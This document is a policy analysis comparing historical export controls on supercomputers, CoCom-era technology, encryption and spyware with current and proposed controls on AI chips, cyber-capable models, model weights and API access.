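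One proposal was to control clusters by restricting the network equipment that links computers. Critics objected that the equipment was cheap and that other countries sold it too. BIS tried a version of this in 2022, when it included connection speed in its first limit on AI chips, but dropped the speed criterion after Nvidia built the A800. The November 2026 rule on rented chips deals with clusters more directly, because it counts all the computing a Chinese customer gets from a data centre, not just the speed of each chip.

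### Does this record predict failure for chip controls?

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, considers the supercomputer controls a failure that bears on AI. Buyers got around the MTOPS limits on computer performance by combining weaker chips, and officials had to keep raising the limits as chips improved. He says the controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, and he expects the AI chip controls to strengthen that industry further. He also counts the controls on satellites and drones as failures. When Washington restricted satellite exports, the European Union paid for its own companies to replace American suppliers. In *H200*, a republished version of his article, Lewis says the lesson is to capture the market instead of restricting exports.

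Lewis is right that clusters defeated the MTOPS limits, but clustering is a much more expensive way around the AI limits. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP, the score BIS uses for AI chips, of about 16,000. A Chinese company that could buy only chips with a TPP of 2,400, half the current limit, would need about 670,000 of them to match 100,000 H100s, along with buildings, electricity and connections. It would also have to find a supplier. In 2000 ordinary shops sold the parts for a cluster, whereas BIS can restrict Nvidia's weaker chips too, as it did for three months with the H20.

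His point about raising the limit may prove stronger. The MTOPS limit became absurd because ordinary PCs reached it, and the same could happen to the AI limit if future laptops have chips as powerful as today's data-centre chips.

Buyers of supercomputers and AI chips also want the computing power for different purposes. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, and by the end of the 1990s a mass-market processor was about four times as powerful. Once a shop in Hong Kong sold enough computing power to design a fighter, denying China a faster machine could no longer prevent it from designing one. The largest AI training runs keep growing, so a chip limit can still hold back a company that wants to match the leader, though not one that wants only a particular dangerous ability.

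The computer controls may have had some effect before the government relaxed them. In 1998, GAO criticised the study that the government had relied on to relax them, because it lacked evidence that fast computers couldn't be controlled. The government also knew little about which countries could use such computers for which weapons, so nobody can say how much the controls slowed Chinese or Russian weapons work.

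Some evidence suggests that enforcement was weak. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, after the US government had refused to approve computers for Russian nuclear work. Moving them to a commercial centre in the same town took two years of negotiation. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which returned it in 1997. By January 2002, American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 checks on where goods exported to China had gone. People who smuggle AI chips today use middlemen like the Hong Kong distributor.

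Lewis's list is a weak basis for predicting failure in general, because he chose cases that went badly. He also says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the encryption controls ended, which is hard to reconcile with how little general-purpose foreign software the National Research Council found in 1996. But he accepts that a few controls succeeded, such as those on the know-how for making parts of military jet engines. Those closely resemble the present controls on chipmaking machines. His evidence therefore suggests that restricting ASML's machines is more likely to work than restricting Nvidia's chips.

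### Did CoCom work?

Western allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic technology away from the Soviet bloc. It ran from 1949 to 1994, and its members included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They met in Paris to agree lists of restricted goods, and they could veto one another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom and produced the 1998 terms on encryption, gives governments no such veto.

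Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". McLoughlin and Fergusson also say CoCom had an impact, which they think became clear when the Eastern bloc collapsed and outsiders saw how woeful its technology was.

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article on CoCom and China, is more cautious. It cites the economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology found that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on the Soviet armed forces. It also reports that in 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls put the American lead in electronics at two to five years and partly credited the controls. The Pentagon later calculated that the lead in microelectronics had fallen from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years by the mid-1980s, because the Soviets had acquired so much Western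 technology.

These estimates are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon had reasons to produce both, since a long lead made its controls look effective and a shrinking one helped it argue for stricter controls. The estimates also measure the whole American lead, most of which might have existed without CoCom.

The Soviet economy is the main alternative explanation. Soviet agencies stole or bought a great deal of Western equipment but used it badly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. At one chemical plant, managers made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to say how many hands to use and how many times to turn the valve.

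China is much better at using foreign technology than the Soviet Union was. Its companies improve on that technology and sell the results abroad, and they have hired engineers from ASML and TSMC. CoCom is therefore evidence that a group of governments can keep a restriction going for decades, but it is weaker evidence that a similar restriction would hold China back.

Even coordination among allies took constant effort. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment, which the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused to sell to them, but agreed after learning that French companies were selling them similar machines. The United States was not always the strictest country either. In 1993 it raised the speed threshold in its supercomputer agreement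 with Japan to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500.

The allies also resented American pressure. The historians Krige and Daniels recount how the Reagan administration tried to make British, French and West German companies break their contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments refused, and the administration backed down. Dutch and Japanese officials could react the same way if the United States keeps adding to its chip controls.

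### The rule that caught the defenders

Governments began restricting spyware after the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive regimes were using Western surveillance products against dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to control tools for "intrusion software" (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). The definition covers software built to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software must also either extract data or change how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside.

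The controls covered products that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console a police officer uses to infect a suspect's phone and read the messages it sends back. They didn't cover the intrusion software itself, which makes sense because a dissident might otherwise have needed a licence to take an infected phone abroad. But the members also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, and security researchers work with that kind of information every day.

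The American draft came out on 20 May 2015. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The draft covered products that companies use to test their own networks, as well as unpublished research on how to exploit flaws. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with a "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

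Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's program and writes code to demonstrate it. She could have put the code on the internet, where criminals would see it too, because export law generally exempts published information. But she might have needed a licence to send it privately to the company so that it could fix the flaw first. She might have needed another to show it to an Indian colleague at the next desk, because of the deemed-export rule.

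Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition also covered ordinary security products, since these often change how other programs run. Automatic updaters also change how programs run. Just Security described how hard it was to write a rule that would cover FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, without also covering updaters and information about software flaws.

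BIS withdrew the draft after receiving many critical comments. Katie Moussouris, who advised the American delegation and later signed the letter against the June 2026 order, wrote in The Hill that every other Wassenaar member had already adopted the controls. This suggests that part of the problem was how broadly BIS proposed to apply the wording, though the companies also objected to the wording itself.

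The United States failed to get the definitions narrowed in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The members made three main changes:

- The rule on software now covered only products specially designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operated or communicated with it.
- It exempted updates that a computer's owner had authorised.
- The rule on technology exempted information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

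The United States issued its own rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule restricts exports for malicious use and exports to certain countries and governments, but allows most ordinary security work, including network testing. The rule is much better than the 2015 draft, but it isn't simple. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) begin by explaining what counts as a "cybersecurity item".

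### What the spyware companies did

The controls had some effect on sellers. VUPEN, a French company that sold ways to exploit unknown flaws, responded to the 2013 agreement by saying it would sell only to approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security. In 2015 its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, launched a similar business called Zerodium in the United States, which had not yet adopted the controls. He may have chosen the United States for other reasons, such as its many customers, but the difference in rules made the move easier.

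Other companies didn't need to move, because their own governments gave them licences. Italy let the spyware company Hacking Team export widely until 2016, when it withdrew the company's general permission. Hinck reports that revelations about European companies selling surveillance products to Middle Eastern dictators continued after the European Union adopted the controls in 2015, though he doesn't date the sales. Israel's law adopts the Wassenaar lists, though Israel isn't a member. It proposed a stricter definition of intrusion software in early 2016, but within months it reduced its licence requirements instead.

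Israel's NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware with the defence ministry's approval. In November 2021 the United States put the company on the Entity List, which restricted what NSO could buy from Americans but not whom it could sell to. An agreed list of controlled products does little to stop a sale that the seller's government supports.

### Matching the cases to parts of AI

| Part of AI | Closest precedent | Main similarity | Main difference |
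|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Fast computers | Officials limit the speed of a physical product, and buyers can combine slower ones | A few companies make AI chips, but anyone could buy the parts for a cluster |
| Models with strong cyber abilities | Tools for intrusion software | Defenders need much the same tools as attackers | Spyware has a narrow purpose and few customers, while a model has many uses and millions of users |
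| Published weights | Encryption software | Anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it | A new leading model takes thousands of chips, but a new encryption program took one programmer |

The difference in the second row makes the 2017 solution hard to copy for AI. Officials could narrow the spyware controls to products "specially designed" for command and control because a spyware console has no other use. A general-purpose model isn't specially designed for anything. Controls that relied on that phrase would miss the models that worry officials most, and controls without it would again cover tools that every programmer uses.

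The exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks are easier to copy, because they depend on what someone is doing rather than how the product works. The June 2026 order had no such exemption when it began. An AI provider could apply this kind of exemption more reliably than BIS can, because the provider sees what customers ask its model to do, while the seller of a testing tool usually can't see how buyers use it. But the provider would have to check who is asking, since attackers and defenders make much the same requests.

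None of these cases fits API access well. The closest precedent is the satellite policy on Lewis's list. American officials preferred companies to sell satellite pictures rather than the satellites themselves, because this gave officials more control over who could see what. An AI company does something similar when it sells a model's answers but keeps its weights. Lewis counts the satellite policy as a failure because foreign companies built their own small satellites that took good enough pictures.
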